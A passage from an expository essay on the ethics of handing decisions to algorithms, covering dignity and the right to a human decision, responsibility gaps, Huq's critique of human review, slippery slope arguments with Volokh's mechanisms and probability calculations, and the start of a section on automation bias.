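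The argument also condemns some human decisions. A judge who sentences thirty people before lunch by reading figures off a chart bears the weight of those decisions no more than the clerk does. Susienka would accept this, since she thinks it is a failing in us if we feel nothing about such decisions. But replacing this judge with a program would then deprive the defendants of nothing they were getting, only of the prospect of something better, such as a less crowded court. Susienka makes this point about society as a whole, arguing that turning to AI because people judge one another badly means giving up on their doing it well.

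She also objects that a machine judges people who resemble the defendant in a few respects, rather than the defendant. Judith Simon, who helped lead the Ethics Council's work, made a similar point at the presentation of its report, *Mensch und Maschine* (Buyx, Nida-Rümelin and Simon, 2023). Even if software gives a 99% chance that someone will commit a crime, Simon said, nobody can know that this person isn't the one in a hundred who won't. Simon is right, but a human judge can't know this either, and a judge who refuses bail is also relying on how similar people have behaved. The judge's advantage is being able to hear what makes this case different, for example that the defendant no longer lives with the brother he used to steal with. Language models can now read a letter that explains this, so this part of the argument will probably weaken as machines improve. The part about bearing weight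 will weaken only if machines come to share human vulnerability.

The other half of Susienka's argument concerns the people who hand decisions over. She borrows the philosopher John Dewey's idea of "effective responsibility", the sense that one has a real part in shaping one's society. Dewey thought democracies start to break down when people lose it. Susienka also cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Suppose a statute requires five years in prison for a 19-year-old who carried a package for a friend. A program would pass that sentence without anyone being troubled by it, whereas a judge might find it outrageous and say so, and enough such complaints might lead the legislature to change the statute.

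This second half is a prediction about habits, so it needs evidence like the research on skill loss. It is also more plausible for some jobs than others. A judge who never passes sentence may well stop asking whether sentences are just, but a tax official who no longer adds up columns has lost little that matters to democracy.

Susienka's argument counts against letting a machine settle these serious cases. It counts equally against nominal approval, since a judge who signs a decision without examining it has not endorsed it. A judge could still, under it, take a machine's advice and then decide. The argument is not a red line, because Susienka accepts that using the machine may sometimes be the best option overall, for instance when the alternative is a long delay. She asks only that people recognise what they are giving up. She wants public debate to settle which decisions deserve protection.

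### When nobody can fairly take the blame

This complaint is easy to confuse with an older one, the responsibility gap, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. People can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine usually meets both conditions, or enables the user to meet them by providing a manual. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither its maker nor its user could have foreseen or prevented. If it then harms someone, Matthias argued, no person can fairly be blamed, and neither can the machine.

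Susienka's complaint applies even when a system makes no mistakes, whereas a responsibility gap arises when something goes wrong. If a program correctly refuses a patient an operation that would not have helped, there is no harm for anyone to answer for, but the patient may still have wanted a doctor to decide. A responsibility gap can also arise without any failure of recognition. If a learning system opens a dam's gates at the wrong moment and floods an empty barn, the farmer will want to know who is to blame, but nobody owed the farmer a personal judgment about the barn.

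The two problems also call for different remedies. The law can make a hospital pay for harm whether or not anyone was at fault, which compensates the victim but does nothing for recognition. It also leaves Matthias's question open, because a hospital can owe payment without being to blame. The German Ethics Council insists that only people can bear responsibility, and recommends that every technical process end with a person who has the power to decide and must answer for the decision. Matthias could agree that machines cannot bear responsibility and still ask whether this person knows and controls enough to deserve the blame. If not, the requirement creates what Karen Yeung, in a 2019 study for the Council of Europe that Susienka quotes, describes as a moral crumple zone, a person who mainly serves to absorb blame for a system they only partly control.

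Responsibility gaps may be rarer than Matthias thought. Someone who keeps a tiger can't predict what it will do, but is still to blame if it gets out and mauls a neighbour, because keeping a tiger was reckless. A hospital that adopts a program it knows to be unpredictable may be to blame in the same way. This argument works less well when adopting the program was reasonable, for example because it makes half as many mistakes as the doctors did. The hospital then wasn't reckless, and one of the remaining mistakes may be nobody's fault.

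### A right to a human decision

If being judged by a person matters in itself, people may have a right to it. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas defends a qualified form of this right. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he opposes the view that ethics is about satisfying as many human preferences as possible, which he considers too influential among computer scientists and economists. He thinks that procedures matter as well as outcomes. In an interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he points out that people value trial by their peers even if a legal expert would reach better verdicts, and self-government even if a benevolent dictator would choose better policies. For the same reason, he says, a machine with better results might still lack the reciprocity and solidarity possible when one human judges another. A juror who convicts a neighbour could one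 day be tried by a jury that includes that neighbour.

*The right to human decision* (2026) distinguishes three main forms of the right to a human decision. People may have a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a person decide from the start, or a right that machines never make certain kinds of decision. According to the paper, governments that together govern most of the world's population have endorsed some version of the right.

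In 1978 France forbade courts to base a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. The best-known current rule of this kind in Europe is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases that national law permits. Under the official guidance, the article doesn't apply if a person meaningfully reviews the decision, but the regulation doesn't explain how to tell meaningful review from nominal approval. American courts have moved in a similar direction. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a computer's risk score but held that the score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender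 can safely stay in the community.

The form of the right should depend on the reason for it. If the purpose is to respect the defendant, as in the first half of Susienka's argument, the defendant should be able to give it up, and a right to opt out seems enough. If the purpose is to keep judges and citizens in the habit of judging, one defendant's consent isn't enough, because others lose something too. That would support keeping machines out of some decisions altogether. Susienka does not want to stop people from choosing an AI judge, which suggests she gives more weight to the first purpose.

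### The case against dignity

Critics object that "dignity" is too vague to support any of this. The philosopher Ruth Macklin called it a useless concept in 2003, and in 2025 Jon Rueda and colleagues urged people working on AI ethics to avoid the word. *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?* (Green, 2025) summarises the critics' case before answering it. Critics complain that the word stops conversations because it stirs strong feelings without giving reasons, and that it often stands in for a more specific value people could name directly, such as equality or autonomy. Both sides of a dispute can also invoke it. For example, a man who needs help in the bathroom may find a robot more dignified than a stranger, while his daughter thinks it undignified that no human comes to help him.

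Green replies that people should clarify complicated words rather than abolish them, and that dignity's Western and Christian origins don't prevent others from adopting the idea. He also argues that dignity serves a practical purpose in international law, where it grounds human rights and so helps to prevent atrocities, and that critics of the word depend on dignity for their own right to speak. The last point is weak, because the critics could base freedom of speech on autonomy or the benefits of open debate. The point about international law is better, but it supports keeping the word in treaties and does little to show that dignity can settle whether a program should allocate flats.

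The demand for clarity can be met in the two cases that matter most here. The German court objected that the state would kill innocent people as a means to save others. Susienka objects that nobody who understood what the sentence meant for the defendant took it on as their own judgment. Both objections can be stated without the word "dignity", and neither reduces to equality or autonomy, since a machine could treat every defendant equally and Susienka's objection would still apply. Rueda and colleagues may be right that writers should name the particular wrong, but both objections still hold when writers do so.

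Other critics agree that respect matters but deny that people are better than technical systems at showing it. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines the possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and rejects them all. (Susienka mistakenly cites him as an advocate of this right.) The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* still considers his analysis the most significant and systematic available.

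Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, points out that appearing before an official can be humiliating. A woman who applies for welfare may have to describe the failure of her marriage to a stranger who has ten minutes for her and may dislike people of her race. A machine doesn't know her, gossip about her or enjoy its power over her. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

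Defenders of human decisions can reply that Huq is comparing a good machine with a bad official, and that the official might do better with more time and fewer cases. This reply is fair only if someone will pay for the extra time. They can also reply that not being insulted is different from being respected. Nobody feels respected by a parking meter, even though it never insults them. But a woman whom officials have insulted for years may reasonably care more about avoiding another insult than about being respected. Susienka grants that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer a machine. She also cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, so the preference isn't confined to people who have suffered such treatment.

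### What human review costs

Huq also argues that a right to human review could lead to more mistakes. Many people who picture this right think of cases like that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for housing assistance failed because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. One conscientious person looked into it and found the error. Huq replies that if everyone who is refused can appeal, reviewers will also hear from people the machine was right to refuse, and will believe some of them.

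Suppose a program refuses 1,000 applications for a benefit, 50 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals. The reviewers correct 40 of the 50 errors, but they also overturn a tenth of the 950 correct refusals, which makes 95 new mistakes. The number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 105.

Whether this is worse depends on what the decisions are about. If the benefit is a month's rent, many people would accept 95 undeserved payments to keep 40 families from losing their homes. If the program had refused bail, the same figures would mean releasing 95 people who should have stayed in custody. Huq argues that one must consider all of a system's errors, not only the one that makes a good story. He adds that who appeals may depend more on wealth and education than on the merits of the case.

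Huq has some evidence that the problem is real. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. The comparison is limited because the guidelines were not a learning system, and because a difference between judges shows a mistake only if we know which judge was right. Studies of probation officers give more direct evidence. When officers overrode a tool that predicted reoffending, the predictions became less accurate overall. Huq also mentions Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave up an effective program for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents. The people who took over the job found far fewer defective pipes.

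These findings suggest that a right to a human decision can lead to more errors, but they don't refute the argument from respect, which was never about accuracy. Someone might accept a few more errors at a murder trial in exchange for a human jury, much as people already accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions. Flint's residents got much less in return for errors in finding defective pipes, which can poison people, because no one needs whoever decides where to dig to recognise their humanity.

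Huq would keep machines away from questions with an ethical component, and from those where there is nothing suitable to predict, such as how good a teacher is if no measure captures it. Elsewhere he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that uses sound data, meets industry standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. In practice, he and Susienka might both have a person decide what punishment a murderer deserves. They disagree more about frequent decisions that depend largely on predictions, such as bail and welfare. Huq's limit also depends on what machines can do, since he writes that they are unsuitable for moral questions until someone finds a way to settle morals by machine. If that happened, his reason for excluding them would no longer apply, but Susienka's still would.

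### Getting used to it

Individual rights also do little to protect a culture from change. People might each have good reasons to accept a machine's decision and still together produce a society that none of them wanted. Weizenbaum's fear that people would come to see themselves as mere objects was partly about a change of this kind.

The German Ethics Council warns that people may come to think of themselves as machines, or of machines as having minds. It traces both mistakes to two theories. Behaviourism explains what people do as responses to stimuli and ignores their inner lives. Functionalism holds that a mental state is whatever performs a certain function, so a computer could in principle have one. The council rejects functionalism and maintains that human reason depends on having a body and a life among other people.

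To support the fear about culture, Weizenbaum needs a claim about what people get used to, rather than such a disputed premise. Many philosophers are functionalists, and someone who believes that the mind works like a program can still believe that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. The council comes closer to a claim about habit when it discusses predictive policing, in which software forecasts crimes and likely offenders. It warns that such software may reduce individuals to classifications and draw attention away from the social causes of crime. A police officer who receives a list of high-risk names every morning may gradually come to think of burglary as something those people do, and stop wondering why it increased after the factory closed.

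Huq is more relaxed about such changes. He suggests that the wish for a human decision-maker may be a product of present experience, and that what now seems dehumanising will seem sensible and ordinary to our children. He may well be right about the children, but Weizenbaum could have used the same words to describe the harm. If people stop feeling that anything is missing, asking them whether they are satisfied will not show whether nothing was missing or they have lost the ability to notice.

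Most changes of this sort have been harmless. Hardly anyone misses having a bank clerk decide whether a customer could withdraw $50. Asking what people can still do seems a better way to tell harmless changes from harmful ones than asking how people feel about the change.

### Whose agency grows?

The Ethics Council judges a delegation by whether it extends or diminishes human authorship, meaning people's capacity to originate their own actions and direct them by principles they have set themselves. Delegating should extend this capacity. A program that finds tumours earlier gives patients more treatments to choose from and can give doctors more time to talk to them. The council therefore holds that where careful studies show such a program is better than conventional treatment, all the patients concerned must have access to it. It also warns that doctors may lose skills they no longer practise.

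The difficulty is that one system can extend one person's authorship and reduce another's. The council's example is an Austrian system that predicts how likely an unemployed person is to find work again. Critics accused it of serving the goal of saving money over the individual's need for help. Suppose a job centre adopts a similar program, and a caseworker with 200 clients sees that Maria, a 54-year-old bookkeeper, has a score of 22%. The caseworker can now decide in a minute what used to take an hour, and can defend the decision with a number. What happens to Maria depends on how the centre uses the score:

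| How the centre uses the score | The caseworker | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Only the caseworker sees it, and a low score rules out retraining | Saves time and has a ready justification | Loses the course and has nothing to argue with |
| Both see it, and a low score leads to a longer interview | Spends more time where it may help | Can correct the record and explain her plans |
| Maria can test how different courses would change it | Has less control over the conversation | Can choose a course that improves her chances |

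The prediction is the same in every row and may be equally accurate. A more accurate program would not help Maria in the first row, and it might hurt her, because the caseworker would have even less reason to listen to her. The council therefore wants planners to ask whose authorship a system extends and whose it reduces, paying particular attention to people who are already vulnerable.

This is a useful question, but the council doesn't say what to do when the answers conflict. If the first arrangement lets the centre help 500 more people a year, those people also gain options, and somebody has to weigh their gain against Maria's loss. The answer also depends on what the arrangement is compared with. Maria's old caseworker may have thought that women over fifty should retire, and then even a secret score might improve her position. The council acknowledges that data-based systems can expose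 such human prejudice.

To keep officials from approving a program's recommendations in name only, the council suggests considering whether they should have to give reasons when they follow a recommendation rather than when they depart from it. This would reverse the usual incentive to agree, since normally only officials who disagree have to explain themselves. But it would take up much of the time the program saves and, if Huq's evidence about probation officers holds more widely, encourage overrides that make decisions worse. An agency could try the rule in some of its offices, then compare errors and what claimants say about their treatment with those in the other offices.

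The council goes further where an activity needs a personal encounter to achieve its purpose, and rules out replacing people completely. Assessing what help someone needs may be an example, because the conversation itself can restore some of a person's sense of being able to act. How much this prohibits depends on how one describes the purpose. A program is allowed to do all the work if a welfare office exists to pay people the right amount, but replacing the caseworker defeats the purpose if the office exists to help people take charge of their lives again. The agency may decide which purpose applies when it writes the software specification, long before Maria loses her job.

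## When is a slippery slope argument sound?

Some of the objections to delegation discussed so far are predictions. Weizenbaum feared that therapy by computer would change how patients saw themselves, and Susienka fears that people who leave hard judgments to machines will lose the habit of judging. Anyone who opposes an otherwise acceptable first step because of such a prediction is making a slippery slope argument, which most critical-thinking textbooks class as a fallacy.

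The textbooks are right about the worst examples, in which a speaker names a small change and a disaster but gives no evidence that one will lead to the other. But the quality of the examples varies a great deal. *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* (Corner, 2008) compares three. An American campaign group argued that if gay couples could marry, people would one day want to marry their pets. Opponents of voluntary euthanasia argue that legalising it will lead to "medical murder". Critics of voluntary identity cards in Britain argued that the cards would become compulsory. Few people would accept the first argument and many would accept the third, though all three have the same form, so the form can't be what makes the first one weak.

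When a slippery slope argument is unsound, the fault is in its evidence rather than its form. *The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) treats a fallacy of this kind as an argument that makes its conclusion only slightly more probable. An argument of the same form could be strong if the evidence were better. It can't prove that the last step will come, but it can still be a good reason not to take the first, just as a doctor can be right to advise a smoker to stop without being able to prove that the smoker will get cancer.

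### Horrible results and arbitrary lines

In *Which slopes are slippery?*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1995) distinguished two complaints about slopes. In what he called the horrible result argument, the objection is to what lies at the bottom of the slope. His example is experiments on spare embryos from in vitro fertilisation. The rules allow these experiments for a limited period, and opponents predict that the period will keep getting longer until scientists are experimenting on developed embryos. In the arbitrary result argument, the objection is to the slope itself. Wherever the rules stop, an embryo one day past the limit is hardly different from one a day short of it, so no stopping point seems justified. Someone could make this second complaint even if they were certain that nobody would extend the period.

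The second complaint is the weaker one. Corner and his co-authors give an extreme version, which argues that a foetus about to be born is sentient and one second can't make the difference, so it was sentient a second earlier, and a second before that, and so on back to conception. The reasoning fails because many differences too small to matter can add up to one that does. If two ends of a range differ in an important way, a society may need to draw a line between them, and it has to choose an exact point even though a neighbouring point would have done as well.

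Williams also distinguished a reasonable line, which there is a decent argument for drawing, from an effective one, which people can in fact defend. A voting age of 18 is fairly arbitrary, since nobody becomes wiser overnight, but it is easy to keep because a birth certificate settles every case. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) gives an example of a reasonable line that is hard to defend. Courts might relax a rule of criminal procedure only for especially serious crimes. The distinction is sensible, but judges are reluctant to tell a legislature that a crime it considers serious is not, so they may end up applying the exception to more and more offences.

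People who dismiss a slippery slope argument often show only that the first step differs from the last. This answers the arbitrary result argument, but to answer the horrible result argument, they have to show that the people who decide later will probably respect the difference.

### How one step leads to another

Volokh thought the metaphor of a "slippery slope" hid several different processes. He defined a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision someone might like materially raises the probability that others will later make a decision that person opposes. He looked for the ways this could happen. His examples come mostly from American politics, and he made up the voting figures to show what is possible.

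The first step may make the next one cheaper. Suppose a city is considering video cameras on its street lamps. A fifth of voters want no cameras. Another fifth want cameras, but only if the police erase the recordings quickly and don't use face recognition. The other three-fifths want cameras with permanent archives and face recognition. In each of the last two groups, 30% would vote no because of the expense. A proposal for the full system would get 42% of the vote and fail, but a proposal for plain cameras would get 56% and pass. Suppose the city installs plain cameras, and a few years later someone proposes adding archives and face recognition at no extra cost. Since the cameras are already up, nobody objects to the expense, and the proposal gets 60%. The moderates who voted for plain cameras have helped bring about the result they like least, although nobody has changed their mind about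 surveillance.

A first step can also remove legal obstacles to a later one. American police are not allowed to search every house for guns, but Volokh argues that a register of owners could give them grounds for a warrant to search the homes of people who kept a gun after a ban. A government can also learn how to run a large programme by running a small one, which makes the large one less risky to propose.

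A second mechanism begins when people break the new rule. Suppose marijuana is legal, any change in the law needs 55% of the vote, and voters rank the options like this:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Legal | Lightly enforced ban | Strictly enforced ban |
| 20% | Legal | Strictly enforced ban | Lightly enforced ban |
| 20% | Lightly enforced ban | Legal | Strictly enforced ban |
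| 10% | Lightly enforced ban | Strictly enforced ban | Legal |
| 10% | Strictly enforced ban | Legal | Lightly enforced ban |
| 30% | Strictly enforced ban | Lightly enforced ban | Legal |

A strict ban would fail if someone proposed it now, because only 50% prefer it to legal marijuana. A lightly enforced ban would pass with 60%. Once it was law, 60% would also prefer strict enforcement to light enforcement, so the strict ban would pass. The 20% in the second row decide this second vote. They would rather have no ban, but they prefer a strict ban to a law that people ignore. The strict ban would then stay, because only 50% would vote to make marijuana legal again.

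Volokh calls preferences like theirs multi-peaked, because these voters like both extremes better than the middle. A wish for equal treatment can have the same effect. Some voters may oppose state vouchers for private schools but think it worse to exclude religious schools than to give vouchers for all private schools. If there are enough of these voters, a scheme that excludes religious schools will lead to one that includes them.

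The third mechanism does change people's minds. Few people have time to study most policies, so they reasonably treat the law as evidence of what is right. A person asked whether peyote is dangerous may answer that it probably is, since Congress banned it. In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed police to record, without a warrant, the telephone numbers a person dialled. When Congress considered similar tracking of email and web pages in 2001, people argued about whether the internet was like the telephone, and few asked whether the earlier ruling had been right. The court had reasoned partly that telephone customers knew the company kept records, because they saw long-distance calls on their bills. This reason did not apply to the internet, but by then people had stopped discussing it.

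A first step can also make the next one look moderate. Volokh cites an experiment in which half the participants thought a mid-priced camera was a better deal than a cheap one. When the experimenters added an expensive camera, participants preferred the mid-priced one to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, a total ban on handguns is the most extreme option when the alternatives are a ban on cheap handguns and no ban. Once cheap handguns are banned, the total ban may become the middle option, between the existing law and a ban on all firearms. Volokh expects attitudes to be most likely to change where people have no strong views and the subject seems to call for expertise, as is the case for many decisions about technical systems.

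People may also let a change through because it seems too small to be worth opposing. Most voters have never seen a .50-calibre rifle and don't much care if a legislator proposes banning it. They leave the matter to politicians and lobby groups they generally trust, and anyone who campaigns against the ban looks like an extremist. Journalists have little interest in the sixth or seventh step of a series. A determined minority can therefore win several small changes that the public would have rejected if they had been proposed together.

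Finally, a first step can shift political power. Suppose half of voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half favour it by 75% to 25%. The ban fails, with 52.5% of voters against it. The legislature then requires expensive safety training for new buyers, and over the years the proportion of voters who own guns falls to 40%. Opinion within each group is unchanged, but 53% of voters now support the ban. A victory can also make a movement look stronger than legislators had supposed. After the House of Representatives passed a gun control bill in 1991, supporters announced that the gun lobby was no longer invincible and looked forward to further laws.

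These examples show that a slope can exist even when everyone is fairly sensible, but they don't show how often it happens. Registration came before confiscation in England, New York City and Australia, but Volokh admits that nobody can be sure registration helped cause confiscation. The slope also disappears if the preferences change a little. Suppose 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want plain cameras and 30% want the full system, and those at each extreme like the opposite extreme least. The moderates can then join the full-system voters to install cameras, and join the no-camera voters to block the full system. A critic who predicts a slide therefore has to say which mechanism will cause it and give some reason to think the conditions for it are present.

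### Why not simply stop later?

An obvious objection to slippery slope arguments is that people who can tell a good step from a bad one now will still be able to do so later. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman call this the automaton objection, because anyone making such an argument seems to treat future decision-makers as automata who cannot help doing the wrong thing.

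Volokh answers that "we" in the objection refers to two different groups. The moderates in the camera example could tell plain cameras from face recognition at every stage, but they were only a fifth of the electorate, and the others drew the line elsewhere. His answer doesn't cover a person who decides alone, but such a person may change between the first decision and the last. An alcoholic who can refuse a first drink may be unable to refuse a fifth. An institution can change similarly, like the city whose engineers had not run its waterworks by hand for thirty years.

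Rizzo and Whitman also describe what they call the presentism objection. It holds that if people do take the last step, it must look desirable to them at the time, and the judgment of people today shouldn't count for more than theirs. Huq similarly suggested that our children may find machine decisions perfectly sensible.

History gives this objection considerable force. *Living on a Slippery Slope* (LaFollette, 2005) quotes a preacher who argued in the 1840s that freeing slaves would have "terrible consequences", such as black governors, legislators and judges. He was right that freeing slaves could lead to black people holding these offices, but wrong that this would be terrible. LaFollette grew up in Nashville hearing white people warn that if black people could sit at the front of the bus, they would soon want to marry white people's daughters. To be sound, a slippery slope argument needs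 a true prediction and a bad result, and the people making it may be in a poor position to judge whether the result is bad.

But later approval does not always mean that people have learned something. In the marijuana example, the decisive voters still think there should be no ban, and they support strict enforcement only because the alternative has become worse. Even a sincere change of mind may rest on a mistake. Crime may fall after a new gun law because there are fewer young men, and voters may credit the law and ask for a stricter one. Later approval therefore counts in favour of a change if people have seen good evidence about the results, but it counts for much less if they approve because the practice is legal and familiar.

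### The case for giving the argument up

LaFollette accepts that some slippery slope arguments are sound, but thinks people should avoid them in moral and political debate. His main reason is that the evidence alone supports the conclusion, so talk of slopes adds nothing. A counsellor who tells an alcoholic not to have even one drink at an office party is right, because on earlier occasions one drink led to many, and the counsellor should give that as the reason. Without such a record, the advice would be too cautious, since most people can have a drink without becoming alcoholics. LaFollette compares the counsellor with someone who tells devoted parents not to go out to dinner, because they may end up spending their children's college money on a cruise. Nobody takes this warning seriously, because there is no reason to expect that outcome.

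LaFollette also thinks slippery slope arguments make people fear change while ignoring what happens if nothing changes. Someone who opposes nuclear power because it might lead to a meltdown should also consider what dependence on fossil fuels might lead to. Refusing a compromise can also start a slide. Volokh acknowledges, for example, that blocking a modest gun law may anger the public enough to make a total ban more likely.

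The disagreement is partly about the term. LaFollette wants to reserve "slippery slope" for a slide through a series of small, similar steps, and complains that Volokh's definition includes every argument from bad consequences. In *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, Hinton (2020) goes further and limits the term to cases where taking the first step commits a person to accepting the next, or at least leaves them unable to oppose it rationally. On this view, an argument based on a prediction of what voters will do is an ordinary argument from consequences. This classification may be tidier, but a voter deciding about the cameras has as much reason to worry as before, because arguments from consequences can be good ones.

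LaFollette's demand for evidence is more important, and Volokh largely agrees with it. He thinks the bare claim that something starts a slippery slope deserves its bad reputation because it is too abstract. But unlike an alcoholic, a city installing its first cameras has no record to consult, and by the time it has one, it may already have slid down the slope. If the argument names a specific mechanism, people can check that instead. For example, the city could survey residents before the vote to find out how many would want face recognition once the cameras were paid for.

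The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2001 against using slippery slope arguments at all. If some of them are good because people are bad at keeping to distinctions, then people will also be bad at keeping to the distinction between good and bad ones. Once they start using the good ones, they will end up accepting the bad ones too, so they had better use none. This is itself a slippery slope argument, and Corner and Hahn reply in *Evaluating the Meta-Slope* (2007) that it fails on both conceptual and empirical grounds. Its weak point is the prediction that people will end up accepting bad arguments. People may keep to some distinctions much better than others, and experiments can test whether they can tell strong slippery slope arguments from weak ones.

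### Working out the odds

The outcome that a slippery slope argument predicts can be improbable even when each step toward it is more likely than not. Suppose the critic of the hospital's dosing program describes six steps that lead from the program recommending doses to the program setting them unquestioned. If the steps are independent and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability of all six is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. If each has a probability of 0.7, the probability of all six is only about 0.12.

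This calculation supports the hospital managers' case, but it may understate the probability of reaching the end of the slope. The steps in a real slope are usually not independent, because in each mechanism Volokh describes, one step makes another more likely. If the first three steps have a probability of 0.7 each, and taking them raises the other three to 0.95 each, the probability of reaching the end is about 0.29 instead of 0.12.

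Whether to take the first step depends on how much it raises the chance of the bad ending, so even a correct probability for the whole chain isn't enough to decide. Suppose the probability of the ending is 0.53 if the hospital adopts the program, but would still be 0.50 without it because of pressure to cut staff. Refusing the program then lowers the risk by only 0.03. If the probability is instead 0.12 with the program and zero without it, refusing lowers the risk by 0.12, which gives the hospital four times as much reason to refuse even though the ending is less likely.

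The hospital can compare this increase with the benefit of the first step. As before, A is adopting the program and Z is the bad ending. Write H for the harm Z would do and B for the benefit of A, in the same units. If the hospital goes by expected value, it should adopt the program when

B > H × [P(Z | A) − P(Z | not A)].

Suppose adopting the program raises the probability of the ending from 0.10 to 0.25, and the harm is 100. The added expected harm is 100 × 0.15 = 15, which outweighs a benefit of 10. Now suppose the hospital can also adopt a firm line, for example that a doctor must always work out the dose before seeing the program's answer, and this cuts the increase in probability to 0.05. The added expected harm falls to 5, and the program is worth adopting. The hospital gains 5 where it would otherwise have gained nothing, so the line is worth having as long as the burden of keeping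 it is less than 5.

A limit can therefore help people who want the first step as well as those who fear the last. Volokh makes the same point about constitutional rights, arguing that if the courts firmly protected a right to own guns, some owners would stop opposing registration because they would no longer expect it to lead to confiscation. Without such protection, voters may reject a measure that most of them think is good, a result Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency. These benefits depend on the limit holding. If the doctors at the hospital soon begin to skip their own calculation, the expected cost rises back to 15.

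The numbers in this calculation are hard to estimate. If the critic can say only that the increase is between 0.05 and 0.25, the expected harm is between 5 and 25, so a benefit of 10 may or may not outweigh it. The calculation still helps the two sides see what they disagree about. In this example, the program is worth adopting if the increase is below 0.10, so they can look for evidence of whether it is, rather than argue about whether the ending is possible.

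Very large harms are hard to weigh because a tiny increase in their probability can decide the result. If the harm is 1,000,000, raising its probability by one in 50,000 adds 20 to the expected harm, which outweighs the benefit. But nobody can estimate so small an increase in a social process, and refusing the first step might raise the probability of the same disaster by just as much. LaFollette points out that a terrible outcome is no reason against an action unless something connects the two, since otherwise people could oppose educating the poor because it might lead to a nuclear meltdown.

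### What makes people believe it

The Cardiff researchers tested whether people respond to probability and harm, the two things that ought to matter. In their 2006 paper, 60 psychology students read short slippery slope arguments on four topics, including euthanasia and identity cards, and rated each from 0 to 10. The researchers varied how likely the outcome seemed and how bad it was. Students found the arguments more convincing when the outcome was more likely or worse. Corner later combined these results with three repetitions, for a total of 313 participants, and found both effects again. But the formula above multiplies probability by harm, so an argument high in both should be especially strong. The combined results did not show this, so people seem to consider both factors but not necessarily combine them as the formula requires.

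Corner also asked 80 students what they thought of voluntary identity cards before and after reading an argument against them. Support fell by 1.25 points on an 11-point scale among those who read a strong version, in which a harsh compulsory scheme was likely to follow, and by 0.25 points among those who read a weak version. This is some evidence against Enoch's prediction, although the researchers had made the difference between the versions fairly obvious.

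In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) investigated what makes the slide from the first step to the last seem likely. Their first experiment confirmed that probability affects how strong these arguments seem. The next two showed that the arguments are stronger when the first and last steps are similar enough for people to put them in the same category. In the last, participants' confidence in their classifications predicted how strong they found the argument, and the strength of this relationship depended on how similar the first and last steps were. In *Slippery Slope Arguments*, Haigh, Wood and Stewart (2016) use drugs as an example. Classifying cannabis as a legal drug makes people more likely to classify cocaine as one later, and the argument is stronger the more alike the two drugs seem.

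An experiment in the 2006 paper shows how one decision can move a boundary. Students read about an invented Finnish scheme that protected land with an unusually high number of large animal species. Places with 224 and 259 species qualified, and places with 114 and 149 did not. Some students were told that a further place with 218 species had qualified, and others that it had 194. They were then asked whether a place with 179 species should qualify. None of the 15 students given the figure of 218 said yes, but 11 of the 15 given 194 did. Other students read the same facts as a slippery slope argument, in which a housing association warned that protecting the further place would lead to protecting the one with 179. They gave the argument an average rating of 2.6 when the further place had 218 species and 4 when it had 194. The students who found the argument more convincing had some reason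 to, since other students given the same figures did extend the category.

This shows that slippage can happen in a laboratory, where students have no stake in the result and nobody is campaigning to stop them. Other things also affect how people respond outside the laboratory. *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch, 2025) reports 15 studies, with samples from four countries, on who is most prone to slippery slope thinking. The studies included an analysis of more than 57,000 comments from political forums on Reddit. According to PsyPost, slippery slope arguments were more common in conservative forums than in liberal ones, and comments that used them tended to get more approval. This approval may show only that readers already disliked the first step, as LaFollette would expect.

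Similarity between the first step and the last is also an unreliable guide to danger. It matters when a slope works by stretching a category, but some slopes work in other ways. Registering guns is not much like confiscating them, yet a register makes confiscation easier. People who judge slopes by similarity may therefore worry too much about some harmless steps and miss others that make the next decision easier to carry out.

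## How does a machine's authority grow step by step?

The critic of the hospital's dosing program predicted that doctors would come to approve its doses without looking. Psychologists have tested such predictions since the 1990s. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This bias can turn a machine's advice into a decision without any change in the rules. The hospital's policy may still require a doctor's approval years after it has become a formality.

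### Advice that people stop checking

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students also had a computer that announced important events and recommended what to do. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer might not be. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who relied on it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. Those with the computer also followed recommendations that the gauges plainly contradicted.

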